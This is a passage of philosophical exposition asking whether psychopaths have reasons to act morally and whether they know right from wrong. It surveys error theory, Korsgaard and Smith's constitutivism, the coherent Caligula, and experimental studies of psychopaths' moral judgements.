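Mackie raised a similar worry in his "argument from queerness" in *Ethics* (1977). He argued that if there were facts that required everyone to act in certain ways, whatever they wanted, they would be unlike anything else we know of, and we would need a special faculty to detect them. A complete description of the swindle would include where the money went, what the neighbour felt and what the man knew. It is not clear where in that description we would find the further fact that her need counts against what he did, even if he doesn't care about it.

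Defenders of such reasons reply that reasons for belief are just as strange. Suppose the swindler reads his neighbour's medical records, and they give him a reason to believe that she is confused. He has this reason even if he would much rather think that her mind is sharp. No instrument could detect that the records count in favour of this belief, either. Terence Cuneo argues in *The Normative Web* (2007) that anyone who rejects moral facts on grounds like Mackie's must also reject facts about what we ought to believe.

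Railton would not accept the comparison. He thinks that reasons for belief also depend on a person's aims, though whether a belief is well founded does not. On his view, the records could strongly support the belief that she is confused even though the swindler has no reason to believe it. Thomas Kelly has a good counterexample to such views. You plan to see a film and don't want to know how it ends, but a friend blurts out the ending. You now have a reason to believe that the film ends that way, even though believing it serves none of your aims and frustrates your wish not to know.

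Others say that the medical records merely make it more probable that the neighbour is confused, and that there is nothing mysterious about probability. But this doesn't explain why the swindler would be under any pressure to believe that she is confused, and the pressure was what seemed strange. Bart Streumer takes the most consistent line in *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), which is that there are no reasons of any kind, for belief or for action. His theory could be true even though he can't then claim that we have a reason to agree with it, and he himself thinks that we are unable to believe it.

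The two cases may differ. A man who never responded to evidence would hardly count as having beliefs, while a man who never responds to other people's needs can still act and plan effectively. Kantians think the second man also fails by a standard that comes with being an agent. So unless we accept Streumer's view, the comparison shows that we can't reject reasons independent of desire just because they are strange, but it doesn't show that the neighbour's need is such a reason.

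### Nothing wrong for anyone

Error theorists agree with Parfit that an act is wrong only if everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they care about. But they also agree with Williams that there are no such reasons, so they think no act is wrong.

Joyce explains this in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) with the Polynesian word *tapu*. People who use the word, which a visitor might translate as "forbidden", mean roughly that a thing carries an invisible contamination that can spread by touch. No such contamination exists, so nothing is tapu, not even a corpse that people would be sensible to leave alone because it might carry disease. Joyce thinks that "morally wrong" also has a false assumption built into it, namely that an act's wrongness gives people a reason not to do it, whatever their desires.

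Joyce accepts Foot's point that rules can apply to people who have no reason to follow them. His example is Celadus, an unwilling gladiator. Celadus would break the rules of combat by throwing sand in his opponent's eyes, but if it would save his life, he has every reason to throw it. Joyce disagrees with Foot about whether we think of morality this way. When we condemn the swindler, we seem to mean more than that he broke the rules of a practice he never wanted to join.

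Error theory gives the psychopath no special exemption. A decent man with the same chance to take the money leaves it alone because he pities his neighbour. Error theorists agree that he has a reason to leave it, but he has that reason only because of his pity, and would lose it if he became callous. As Mackie and Joyce understand the word "wrong", an act is wrong only if there is a reason against it that the agent would still have after such a change. On their view the decent man has no reason of that kind, so taking the money would not be wrong for him either.

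Someone who wants to exempt only the psychopath must therefore say that an act can be wrong because of a reason that depends on the agent's pity. This position is close to Harman's view that "it was wrong of him" is true only of people whom moral considerations can move. It also gives up the idea of wrongness that led Mackie and Joyce to error theory. A critic of realism can't use their argument that wrongness needs unconditional authority and then accept conditional authority when judging decent people.

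Error theory doesn't imply that the psychopath was permitted to take the money either. Error theorists reject all moral verdicts, including "it was all right", which is how we normally hear "it wasn't wrong". Similarly, a man who slides a bishop along a shelf has made neither a legal chess move nor an illegal one. So the psychopath can't claim that he was entitled to the money, or that it would be wrong for his neighbour's friends to take it back. They have as much reason to help her as before, because they care about her.

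The usual objection is that we can be more confident that the swindle was wrong than that wrongness has to involve a reason for everyone. Error theorists answer that people have been equally sure about witches. This is fair, but a concept can survive a mistaken assumption. People once took atoms to be indivisible by definition, and when physicists split them, they kept the word and dropped the assumption. David Lewis suggested something similar about values. Mackie may be right that, strictly speaking, nothing meets all the conditions, but we can loosely apply the name to whatever comes close enough.

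If Lewis is right, Railton and Mackie might agree about everything that happened between the swindler and his neighbour, including that he had no reason to spare her, and disagree only about whether "wrong" is still a good word for what he did. Joyce would say that the word no longer serves its purpose if people can accept that an act is wrong and still ask "so what?" But it can still serve much of that purpose, because the rest of us can use it to say what to prevent, what to teach children and what the man owes, and most of us care about these things.

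Another objection applies Mackie's argument to reasons internalism itself. If you want a haircut, you have a reason to go to a barber. This seems true even if you don't also want to take the means to your ends, so even here you face a demand that you didn't choose. An error theorist can reply that having a reason to go just *is* the fact that going would get you what you want, which isn't strange. But Parfit can then ask why that fact should count as a reason when the fact that someone is about to lose her home does not. The error theorist can't just answer that the man doesn't care about her home, since whether reasons depend on caring is the point in dispute.

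### What can we tell the swindler?

The table shows what each side says about the swindler, leaving aside anything that might happen to serve his own interests or aims.

| | Was the swindle wrong? | Did he have a reason to stop? | Can we tell him anything that should move him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot in 1972, Railton, Brink | Yes | No | No, though we can truly tell him that it was wrong |
| Parfit, Scanlon, Foot in her later work | Yes | Yes | Yes, that his neighbour will lose her home |
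| Mackie, Joyce | No, but it wasn't permissible either | No | No |

None of them claims to know what would motivate him to stop. Parfit and Scanlon would only repeat what he has already heard, and he would still be unmoved. They think he is overlooking something that counts against what he is doing, whereas Foot in 1972 thought he was overlooking nothing and simply didn't care.

Foot and Parfit would both agree with the neighbour that he wronged her and owes her the money, even though they disagree about whether he had any reason not to take it. She can therefore say so without waiting for philosophers to settle that disagreement, and a realist can keep the verdict if either Foot or Parfit is right.

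## Would a fully rational agent have to care about morality?

Someone who accepts both general premises of the psychopathy objection can escape its conclusion by denying step 3, which says that there are agents whom no sound deliberation could move. If nobody is like that, the swindler who feels nothing for his neighbour hasn't thought well enough, and he always had a reason not to take her money. In *A Constitutivist Theory of Reasons* (2013), Michael Smith uses the phrase "the holy grail of moral philosophy" for a proof that each of us would choose to act morally if we responded rationally to our circumstances. Two of the best-known attempts at such a proof are Christine Korsgaard's and Smith's own.

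### From having reasons to valuing everyone

Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later will among his papers that leaves everything to a good-for-nothing nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily destroy it. She would disapprove of herself if she did, but she can ask whether her disapproval is a reason not to. Perhaps she disapproves of such acts only because they usually do harm, and this one would do good. But she can also ask why doing good is a reason, and it isn't obvious when she could stop asking.

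Korsgaard thinks other animals simply act on their desires, while people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. She tries to derive morality from this ability.

1. A person who reflects can act on a desire only if she endorses it as a reason.
2. To decide what to endorse, she needs a principle, and her principles come from some description under which she values herself, such as doctor, mother or believer. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
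3. She could give up most of these descriptions, but she can't stop being a creature who needs some practical identity in order to have reasons at all. This is what Korsgaard means by her humanity.
4. So if she takes anything to be a reason, she must value her own humanity, which is the source of all her reasons.
5. She must also value the humanity of other people, and so take their reasons into account.

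The first two steps don't get us to morality. A man might think of himself as the steward of his own interests, which would make him an egoist. The clannish swindler thinks of himself as a member of his clan, and Korsgaard accepts that her view is partly relativist at this stage.

The next two steps are meant to reduce the relativism. Suppose someone asks the clannish swindler why his clan matters. If he says that people need to belong somewhere, he has appealed to a need that everyone has, including his neighbour. He might just say "because it's mine", but Korsgaard thinks that once he understands why he needs an identity, he has to regard that need as important too. A realist will doubt this, because if music is good in itself, I can value it without first valuing my capacity to value things. Korsgaard can dismiss this possibility only because she has already rejected the idea that things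 have value independently of us.

The argument depends mostly on step 5. Korsgaard agrees with her critics that consistency alone doesn't support it. If my humanity gives me reasons, I have to admit that yours gives you reasons, but not that it gives me any. In a chess game, each player understands why the other wants to win, but that doesn't give either of them a reason to help.

Korsgaard argues that reasons can't be private. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that there couldn't be a language only one person could understand, because if its words meant whatever seemed right to that person, nobody could ever use them wrongly. Korsgaard thinks reasons are like meanings in this respect. If you call my name in the street, I can walk on, but I will be ignoring you and will probably feel that I owe you an explanation. If a stranger is tormenting you, you can ask him how he would like it. He will realise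 that he would resent it and would think his tormentor obliged to stop. Since he would think this simply as one person among others, he has to accept the same obligation to you. Korsgaard says he could avoid this only by hearing your words as mere noise.

But the swindler already hears his neighbour's words as more than noise, since he got her money by listening to her carefully. If she asks how he would like to be robbed, he can say that he would hate it and would do everything he could to prevent it, and that he expects her to do the same. He can say this without thinking that a thief would be obliged to spare him. Wittgenstein's argument shows at most that other people must be able to understand my reasons, not that they must act on them. Korsgaard's examples do show how hard most of us find it to ignore one another, but an egoist will call this a fact about our psychology, and it may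 not be true of psychopaths.

If step 5 did work, it would defeat the psychopathy objection. Korsgaard doesn't claim that moral obligations always override others, but the objection depends on the agent having no reason at all to hold back.

### What we would all want if we were fully rational

Smith accepts moral rationalism and thinks our reasons depend on what we would want if nobody could rationally criticise our desires. He first defended morality on this basis in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and returned to that defence in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024).

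On the 1994 view, I have a reason to do whatever an improved version of me would want me to do in my situation. This improved self knows how to get what he wants, has vividly imagined how things would turn out, and has desires that fit together into a coherent whole. I should follow his advice, which may differ from what he would do. Offered chocolate or an apple, he would eat the apple, but if I could resist the chocolate only by pinching myself painfully hard, he might advise me to eat the chocolate. An act is wrong, roughly, if everyone's improved self would want people not to do it in those circumstances.

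This argument works only if all the improved selves converge on wanting the same thing. Smith needs every possible rational being to agree, not just everyone alive. If all actual people happened to want nothing but pleasure, they would agree by accident, and different acts would be wrong in a world where people wanted something else. In 1994 he was optimistic that moral arguments would bring people closer to agreement as religion lost influence and critical thinking improved.

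Smith now calls this part of the book a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers named Shinger and Shcanlon, after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's arguments, finds what seem to him good reasons to reject them, and makes his own views as coherent as he can. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. If fully rational people would all agree, at least one of them has gone wrong, but Smith can't say which. He can't pick the one who started from true moral premises, because on his theory the moral truth is whatever fully rational people would agree on. In 1994 he suggested that people who go wrong are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits he can't identify these faults without assuming who is right.

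Singer and Scanlon both care about other people. If Smith can't show that reasoning would lead them to agree about morality, he has little hope of showing that it would persuade someone who cares about nobody.

Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of things have their own standard of success. A good parasite, for example, is one that lives well off its host, even if we disapprove of parasites. Smith thinks agents have a standard too, and that an ideal agent reliably does what he has most reason to do, and not by luck.

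An agent whose desires are merely coherent may still fail to get what he wants, because next year he may want something that he is ruining this year, and other people may get in his way. He would be much safer if he and everyone else had two further desires. One is that all agents be able to find out how to get what they want, and to get it. The other is not to interfere with anyone who is doing this, unless that person is interfering with somebody else. Smith concludes that an agent who lacks these desires is open to rational criticism, so everyone has a reason to help others and not to interfere with them. The swindler is interfering with his neighbour's plans for her own savings, so he has a reason to stop, whatever he wants.

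The doubtful move is from "agents are safer if everyone has these desires" to "there is something wrong with my reasoning if I don't have them". A thief is safer in a town where everybody else respects property. This gives him a reason to hope that his neighbours are honest, but not a reason to be honest himself. Smith answers by comparing whole theories of what an ideal agent is and preferring the one whose ideal agents succeed most reliably. On his theory, ideal agents live among other ideal agents, but the thief doesn't, and he can ask why the standards of such a world should apply to him. Smith postpones the argument that his theory is the best one. Michael Bukowski has objected that Smith can't show that ideal agents must have these desires, or that it would matter to the rest of us if they did. Lindeman, in *A Limited Defense of Smith's Constitutivism*, argues that Smith has the resources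 to answer him.

Constitutivism is the attempt to derive our reasons from the nature of action or agency. David Enoch, who criticises Smith's version in *Constitutivism*, is known for an objection that also applies to Korsgaard. Suppose that only someone who values humanity counts as an agent. The swindler can then say that he is content to be a "shmagent", who plans and acts as an agent does but doesn't value humanity. Constitutivists reply that only agents can make decisions, so he can't decide whether to be an agent without already being one. This reply is fair if deciding anything involves valuing humanity. But the swindler seems to make decisions without valuing his neighbour's humanity, which is a reason to doubt that it does.

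### The perfectly coherent Caligula

In 1999, the expressivist Allan Gibbard answered Korsgaard with an imaginary Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula is ideally coherent, knows all the relevant facts, and always takes the best means to his end. He can imagine his victims' agony in every detail, and it delights him. If such a person is possible, sound deliberation would not lead every agent to care about morality.

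Caligula can accept much of what Korsgaard says. He can step back from his desire to torture a prisoner, ask whether it is a reason to act, and decide that it is. He can value himself as the greatest torturer in history. He even agrees that his prisoners have excellent reasons to escape, but he refuses to treat their reasons as his own.

Sharon Street argues in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that agents like this are possible and need not be making a mistake. This follows from her general view of reasons, Humean constructivism. Like Korsgaard, she thinks there are no reasons apart from the point of view of someone who values things. A fact is a reason for you if your other judgements about reasons, together with the non-moral facts, imply that it is one.

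On Street's view, as on Williams's, false beliefs can mislead you about your own reasons. There are also limits to what counts as valuing something. If a man says he has overwhelming reason to save his sister, but sees no reason at all to take the only means of saving her, he doesn't really think he has reason to save her. But these limits only govern how our values must fit together, not which values we start with. Street thinks we got our starting values from evolution, upbringing and chance, and Caligula started with different ones.

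Street tries to make such agents believable by filling in the details, as she does for Parfit's man who doesn't mind agony on future Tuesdays. Her version of him, Indy, is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. He feels the pain calmly, as a Buddhist monk might feel the heat of burning coals, and he has no regrets afterwards. Described like this, he doesn't seem obviously irrational.

Richard Chappell replies in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Indy seems sane only because he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays. Suppose Indy must choose between moderate pain on Wednesday and intense pain next Tuesday, when we will make him believe it is Wednesday so that the pain feels as it would on any other day. If he chooses Wednesday, he does mind suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit thought.

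Chappell's point also makes Street's defence of Caligula look weaker. Street's story makes Indy seem sane by making his pain less bad, but nothing we add to Caligula's story does the same for his victims' pain. However, Indy's choice looks irrational because he is the one who will suffer, and Caligula never harms himself. It is easier to believe that Caligula reasons correctly from horrible values than that someone could reason correctly and choose his own agony for no benefit.

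### If Caligula makes no mistake, is the torture wrong?

Street's view is about reasons, so it doesn't by itself settle whether Caligula acts wrongly. If we add moral rationalism, he doesn't act wrongly, because he has no reason to stop. If we reject moral rationalism, as the early Foot did, he acts wrongly but makes no mistake.

In either case, Street's view, like Williams's, exempts few people, because hardly anyone has values like Caligula's. The people around him also have reasons of their own to stop him.

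Kantians deny that Caligula is coherent. He thinks torture is worth pursuing because he has set it as his goal, but he gives no weight to the goals his prisoners have set themselves, and the only relevant difference he can point to is that his goal is his own. He will say that this difference is enough. Whether he is right depends on the disputed step from valuing my own humanity to valuing yours.

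Kantians have a better reply, which is that describing someone as coherent doesn't make him coherent. A story about a mathematician who discovers the largest prime number may not sound contradictory, but there is no such number. A coherent Caligula could be impossible in the same way. However, Euclid proved that there is no largest prime, and nobody has given a comparable proof about Caligula. Until someone does, it seems more likely than not that he is possible.

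Realists such as Parfit and Scanlon can accept that Caligula's values may be coherent. They think those values can still be mistaken, just as a coherent conspiracy theory can still be false. For them, he is one more counterexample to reasons internalism. Street thinks realists face a worse problem. She argues that if facts about reasons don't depend on what anyone values, and evolution shaped our values by selecting for something else, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched those facts. That is a serious difficulty for realists, but it doesn't make it more plausible that Caligula has no reason to stop.

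### Do psychopaths reason well?

Caligula is imaginary, so some philosophers have looked for real people who reason well and care about nobody. Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, retells the psychologist Elton McNeil's account of his friend Dan, who had a successful career in the media. When Dan was in high school, his best friend died of leukaemia. At the funeral everyone else was crying, and Dan noticed he felt nothing. That night he decided he wouldn't miss his parents if they died either, and went to sleep.

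Denham sets out an argument based on people like Dan but doesn't accept it. If a psychopath understands moral rules as well as we do and reasons just as well, only his lack of feeling can explain why he ignores them. So the rest of us presumably get our morality from our feelings, not our reason.

Shaun Nichols made the best-known case of this kind in 2002. Wonderly explains its basis in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*. Psychopaths had done badly on a test of whether people can tell moral rules from mere conventions. Clinicians also describe psychopaths as emotionally impaired, but in most respects they seem to think normally. Very young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities do well on the test, so Nichols thought poor reasoning couldn't explain why psychopaths fail it.

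This is a good argument against anyone who thinks morality requires only general intelligence. Psychopaths usually have average or above-average scores on intelligence tests, and many are skilled manipulators. But someone can be clever and still be bad at running his own life, and Nichols's critics think this is true of psychopaths.

In 2005, Heidi Maibom pointed out that psychopaths are impulsive, overestimate their own abilities and have trouble changing their behaviour when it stops working. She argued that these problems make it hard for them to choose suitable means to their ends, foresee the consequences of what they do and ask whether everyone could act on the principle they are following. Their poor grasp of moral duties might therefore be a failure of practical reason.

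Jeanette Kennett argues that psychopaths are rational only in the short term. A psychopath may plan to become a professional athlete and decide later the same day to be a doctor instead, while lacking the skills for either and doing nothing to acquire them. Kennett and Steve Matthews call a robbery reported by the psychologist Robert Hare "not just immoral but stupid". A man on his way to a party wanted to buy beer and realised he had left his wallet at home. Rather than walk back, he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed a petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant.

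Kennett thinks a rational agent must also be able to ask whether his desires give him reasons and to control himself accordingly. This is close to Korsgaard's account of what distinguishes people from other animals. According to Wonderly, Kennett cites research suggesting that children begin to develop these abilities at about the same age as they begin to distinguish moral rules from conventions. But abilities can develop at the same age without depending on each other. Some philosophers would also say that a man who never examines his desires is unreflective rather than irrational.

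The finding that psychopaths plan badly also partly reflects how they are diagnosed. Clinicians usually use Hare's revised checklist, which has 20 items worth up to two points each. A score of 30 is enough for a diagnosis, and the average person scores about 4. The items include impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals, so a cold, patient man who manages his affairs well is less likely to be diagnosed as a psychopath.

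Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti reviewed experiments on how psychopaths learn to get what they want. They concluded in 2016 that psychopaths' unusual results probably come from missing certain kinds of information, not from an inability to pursue their goals. In some cases a psychopath may not notice what he would have to do. We would expect someone who was irrational in the way Maibom describes to fail to take means that he knows about. If Jurjako and Malatesti are right, these experiments don't show psychopaths doing that.

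Nichols's critics also question his contrast between reason and feeling. Maibom notes that if a lack of fear or sadness prevents psychopaths from learning through reward and punishment, it damages their reasoning, since learning in this way is a rational ability. Kennett adds that even Kant thought people needed certain feelings to be receptive to the demands of reason. These points make Nichols's evidence less decisive. They also make rationalism less distinctive, because if being rational includes having the right feelings, many of Nichols's allies could agree that a rational person would care about others.

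Wonderly asks why psychopaths' moral failings seem so much worse than their other failings of reason, and critics who blame poor reasoning still have to answer. Many people are impulsive, can't stick to a plan and think too highly of themselves without robbing anyone. Bad planning may explain why Hare's robber didn't go home for his wallet, but not why the attendant's injuries didn't bother him.

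### From actual people to ideal ones

None of this evidence could settle whether a fully rational agent would have to care about morality. In 1994, Smith made a claim about every possible being who has no false beliefs about how to achieve his ends and whose desires are perfectly coherent. No actual person is like that. If psychopaths reason as well as the rest of us, Smith could say that none of us reasons well enough, and that most of us care about other people because of our upbringing. And if psychopaths reason badly, it doesn't follow that they would care about others if they reasoned better. Similarly, if every burglar in a prison were bad at arithmetic, we wouldn't conclude that anyone good at arithmetic would give up burglary.

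Nichols distinguished two claims. He used the evidence about psychopaths against the psychological claim that our moral judgements come from our rational abilities. He used a survey of what ordinary people think against the claim that moral requirements are by definition requirements of reason.

The evidence does matter when we apply the psychopathy objection to a particular man. To conclude that the swindle wasn't wrong for him, we would have to know that sound deliberation couldn't have moved him. If he can't keep a goal in mind from morning to evening, he has probably never deliberated soundly about anything important, and it is hard to say what he would want if he did. A man who spent six months winning his neighbour's trust is a better candidate for someone deliberation couldn't have moved. But he must have been able to imagine her feelings well, and we would still have to find out whether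 imagining them could have led him to pity her.

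## Do psychopaths know that what they do is wrong?

The man who spent six months winning his neighbour's trust asked her not to mention the money to her daughter, and when the bank rang he said he was her nephew. So he knew how other people would see what he was doing, but it doesn't follow that he knew it was wrong. Similarly, a visitor backstage at a theatre may avoid whistling near the actors because he knows they think it unlucky, without believing that it does any harm.

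Philosophers were arguing about how to describe such people before psychologists began testing psychopaths' moral judgements, and that argument makes the experiments easier to interpret.

### The amoralist and the inverted commas

David Brink asks us to imagine someone who regards a demand as a moral demand, not just one his society makes, but doesn't care about it. If the indifferent swindler is such a person, judgement internalism is false, because it holds that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement is at least somewhat motivated to act on it.

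Internalists usually reply, following R. M. Hare (not the Robert Hare of the psychopathy checklist), that the swindler is using "wrong" in inverted commas, only to report what other people call wrong. If so, his indifference is no evidence about people who make the judgement themselves.

This is often the right way to interpret what someone says, but it doesn't fit every case we can imagine. Suppose the swindler has read a lot about farming and concluded that eating meat is wrong, though everyone he knows thinks it is fine. He tells them so and gives his reasons, but still orders steak. He can't be reporting what they think, because they think the opposite. An internalist could say that he is only working out what follows from other people's principles, as an atheist might work out what a religion forbids, or that he must feel some slight reluctance about the steak. Either might be true,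 but we would want evidence for it that doesn't depend on internalism.

Michael Smith defends the internalists with an analogy. In it, a woman blind from birth wears a device that lets her feel the colour of a surface through her skin. She calls tomatoes red as reliably as anyone. Some philosophers would say that she has mastered the word "red", and others that she can't have the concept without the experience, and her reliability doesn't settle who is right. Similarly, Smith thinks, externalists can't establish their view just by pointing out that the amoralist applies the word "wrong" to the correct acts. That seems fair, though it doesn't show that the internalists are right.

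Shaun Nichols asked ordinary people about this in a survey he reported in 2002. Participants read about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has no emotional reaction to hurting others. John has killed people for their money, and he says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Most participants said that John really understands that hurting others is wrong. Nichols also described Bill, a mathematician who has no emotional reaction to hurting people either, but who never does it because he thinks it would be irrational. Most participants denied that Bill really understands that hurting others is wrong.

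This is awkward for internalists who claim that competent speakers find the amoralist unintelligible. But in ordinary speech, "he understands that it's wrong" can mean no more than "he knows it isn't allowed", so the participants may themselves have been using "wrong" in the inverted-commas sense. John also says he knows that what he does is wrong, and the story gives no reason to doubt him.

Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, says that a real amoralist must be competent with moral words, sincerely judge that she ought to do something, and have no motivation at all to do it. Milevski thinks a discovery could refute internalism, though internalists often say none could, since their claim is about what it is to make a moral judgement. Similarly, people used to think that pain was unpleasant by definition, until neurologists described pain asymbolia, a rare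 condition in which brain damage leaves patients completely indifferent to pain.

The third condition is the hardest to check. The swindler may have felt a slight pull towards leaving the money alone and ignored it, and internalists require no more than that. Milevski thinks nobody can reliably show that a person has no motivation at all. Some internalists claim only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, so they could accept that a psychopath makes a moral judgement and is unmoved by it. The experiments on psychopaths therefore bear mostly on the first two conditions, competence and sincerity.

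### Moral rules and school rules

Children as young as three say that if the teacher allowed it, talking in class would be all right but pulling someone's hair would not. Psychologists call the rule about talking conventional and the rule about hair-pulling moral, and they use such questions to test whether people can tell the two kinds of rule apart.

James Blair's theory predicted that psychopaths would fail this test. Many social animals break off an attack when their opponent shows submission, and Blair suggested that signs of distress have a similar effect on humans. In his theory, this mechanism leads a child to see hurting people as bad in itself, and a child who lacked it would learn only that hurting people is against the rules.

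In 1995 Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, he studied people in psychiatric hospitals whom the law classed as having "Psychopathic Disorder", a legal category that is not the same as a high score on Hare's checklist. The psychopaths failed to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, but later writers disagree about whether they treated every rule as conventional or every rule as moral.

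Blair's psychopaths tended to treat every rule as moral, saying that breaking it would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed it. Blair had expected the opposite. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) reports his suggestion that the patients wanted early release and were showing off how seriously they now took rules. On this explanation, they really thought that hurting someone is forbidden in just the way that parking on a double yellow line is. The claim that the psychopaths treated every rule as conventional probably comes from mistaking this explanation for Blair's finding.

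Levy points out that the same answers might instead show that psychopaths see all norms as moral. The other ten patients presumably wanted to get out too, but they still distinguished the two sorts of rule. Blair could reply that psychopaths are more manipulative than most people. His better evidence is that the psychopaths were much less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

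A few unusual patients can skew the results for a group of ten, and attempts to repeat the study have only partly succeeded. Levy describes one attempt that used the youth version of the checklist. Participants with high scores could tell moral from conventional transgressions, but they didn't reliably do it by asking whether someone in authority could permit the act.

The test assumes that moral rules are especially serious, that nobody in authority can waive them, and that they protect people's welfare. Levy shows that these features don't always go together. Pinching someone hurts him, but it is probably less wrong than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. Boxers waive their right not to be punched. Someone who thinks acts are wrong because God forbids them believes that all of morality depends on an authority, yet he surely has moral beliefs. So a person could do badly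 on this test and still know a good deal about right and wrong.

### Sorting a list when you know the proportions

In a study published in 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a list of transgressions and asked which would be wrong even if there were no rule against them. They told the prisoners that exactly half would be, so that no one could make a good impression by condemning everything. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores sorted the list about as well as the others, and the researchers concluded that earlier work had not shown that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

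Levy thinks the new instructions changed the question. Blair had asked patients for their own opinions, whereas the prisoners were in effect predicting which acts most people would call wrong even if the rules allowed them. An anthropologist can make such predictions about a society without sharing any of its views. Knowing how many items belonged in each group also helped the prisoners. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, as we would expect if they were working out a pattern. Although the total psychopathy score made no difference, prisoners did worse if they scored highly on the checklist's affective items, which include lack of remorse and lack of empathy.

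Levy concludes that such prisoners may know the rules without knowing that anything is wrong, because nobody can know what he doesn't believe. This resembles Hare's reply about inverted commas, but it has a different basis. Hare would infer from the psychopath's lack of motivation that he isn't making a moral judgement. Levy predicts that psychopaths who are asked in the right way, and who have nothing to gain by lying, will say that they don't see certain moral rules as binding on them. Levy's view improves on Hare's because it doesn't assume judgement internalism and an experiment could prove it wrong. But it is still only a prediction, and the prisoners' answers fit equally well with their believing that the acts they picked out were wrong.

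Levy also cites studies that divide moral concerns into five areas. Psychopaths score lower than other people on harm and fairness, but the same or nearly the same on authority, loyalty and purity. If this is right, some of them may be less like the swindler who doesn't understand right and wrong than like the clannish one, who sincerely thinks it wrong to inform on a friend but sees little wrong in robbing a stranger.

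### "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you do it?"

The slogan that psychopaths know but don't care comes from *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, a 2010 paper by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser. They gave moral dilemmas known as trolley problems to 14 psychopathic offenders, other offenders and people with no criminal record. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you switch it to a track where it will kill one, and most people think you should. In another, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path, and most people think you shouldn't. The psychopaths' judgements followed the same pattern as everyone else's, although psychopaths have deficits in emotional processing. Cima and colleagues inferred that people don't need normal emotions to make such judgements, and that psychopaths understand the difference between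 right and wrong.

Ayob and Thornton (2014), in *Psychopathy*, object that giving the usual answer doesn't show that someone can make moral judgements. Peter Singer thinks that most people are wrong about the footbridge, because we ought to save as many innocent lives as we can and our horror of pushing someone isn't a reason not to. If he is right, a psychopath who agrees with the majority shares its mistake, and one who disagrees may be reasoning better than the majority. Ayob and Thornton are right that agreement about a hard case shows little, but we would learn more from easy cases, such as whether someone thinks you may push the stranger off the bridge for fun.

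It is also unclear what a psychopath means when he does say that you should push the stranger. In several studies, people with more psychopathic traits have been more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, think such people are unlikely to care more than others about saving lives. They probably care less about harming the one. We can't tell from their answers to the dilemmas which motive they have, or whether they just have a general preference for acting, because saving the most people usually requires doing something.

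Studies may disagree partly because they word the question differently. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave ten dilemmas to 102 French students, 91 of them women. In one, deadly fumes are approaching 53 hospital patients, and you can divert the fumes into a room where one patient is asleep. For each dilemma, the students said whether the act was acceptable and whether they would do it. They also filled in a questionnaire about their own psychopathic traits.

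The table shows how closely those traits were related to choosing to sacrifice one person. A coefficient of zero means no relationship, and *p* is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed.

| Psychopathic traits | "Is it acceptable?" | "Would you do it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 0.01 (*p* = 0.945) | 0.19 (*p* = 0.048) |
| Affective and interpersonal traits | 0.09 (*p* = 0.601) | 0.40 (*p* = 0.029) |
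| Antisocial traits | −0.15 (*p* = 0.603) | −0.18 (*p* = 0.534) |

The coefficient of 0.40 means that scoring ten points higher on affective and interpersonal traits raised the odds of answering "I would" by about half. Tassy and colleagues conclude that these traits affect what people choose but not what they judge acceptable. They add that Cima and colleagues asked for a judgement, while some of the studies that found a difference asked people what they would do.

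This would be good evidence for "they know but don't care" if it were more reliable. The results for choice only just pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A relationship for one question and none for the other doesn't show that the two questions differ, since both coefficients could be inaccurate. The students were also not psychopaths, and their average score was 49 on a scale from 26 to 104. And a student who honestly says that she would divert the fumes and that she thinks it acceptable hasn't shown that she ignores her moral judgements.

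In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021) asked 60 male offenders in German prisons and forensic hospitals what they judged acceptable in a series of dilemmas and what they would do. (Nicole Hauser is not the Marc Hauser who worked with Cima.) Half of the men had checklist scores of 25 or more. The researchers expected psychopathic traits to predict what the men would do but not what they judged acceptable. They also varied whether the men had to think about the victim's feelings. After some dilemmas, the men had to say which emotion they had probably caused. After others, they saw two emotional faces but had to say only whether the victim was male or female. The effects differed between these two tasks and between groups of psychopathic traits, so a single psychopathy score would have hidden much of this variation.

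Hauser and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found that psychopaths do about as well as anyone when a task requires them to take someone else's perspective, but considerably worse when it doesn't. A psychopathic swindler could picture his neighbour's feelings whenever this helped him get her money, but would never think about them otherwise.

A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld pooled the results of many studies. Hauser and colleagues report that it found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. If participants' answers reflect their own views, this finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that psychopaths are simply blind to morality. The finding is still compatible with a serious deficit in a few people, which an average over many participants can hide.

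### Is it all right to frighten people?

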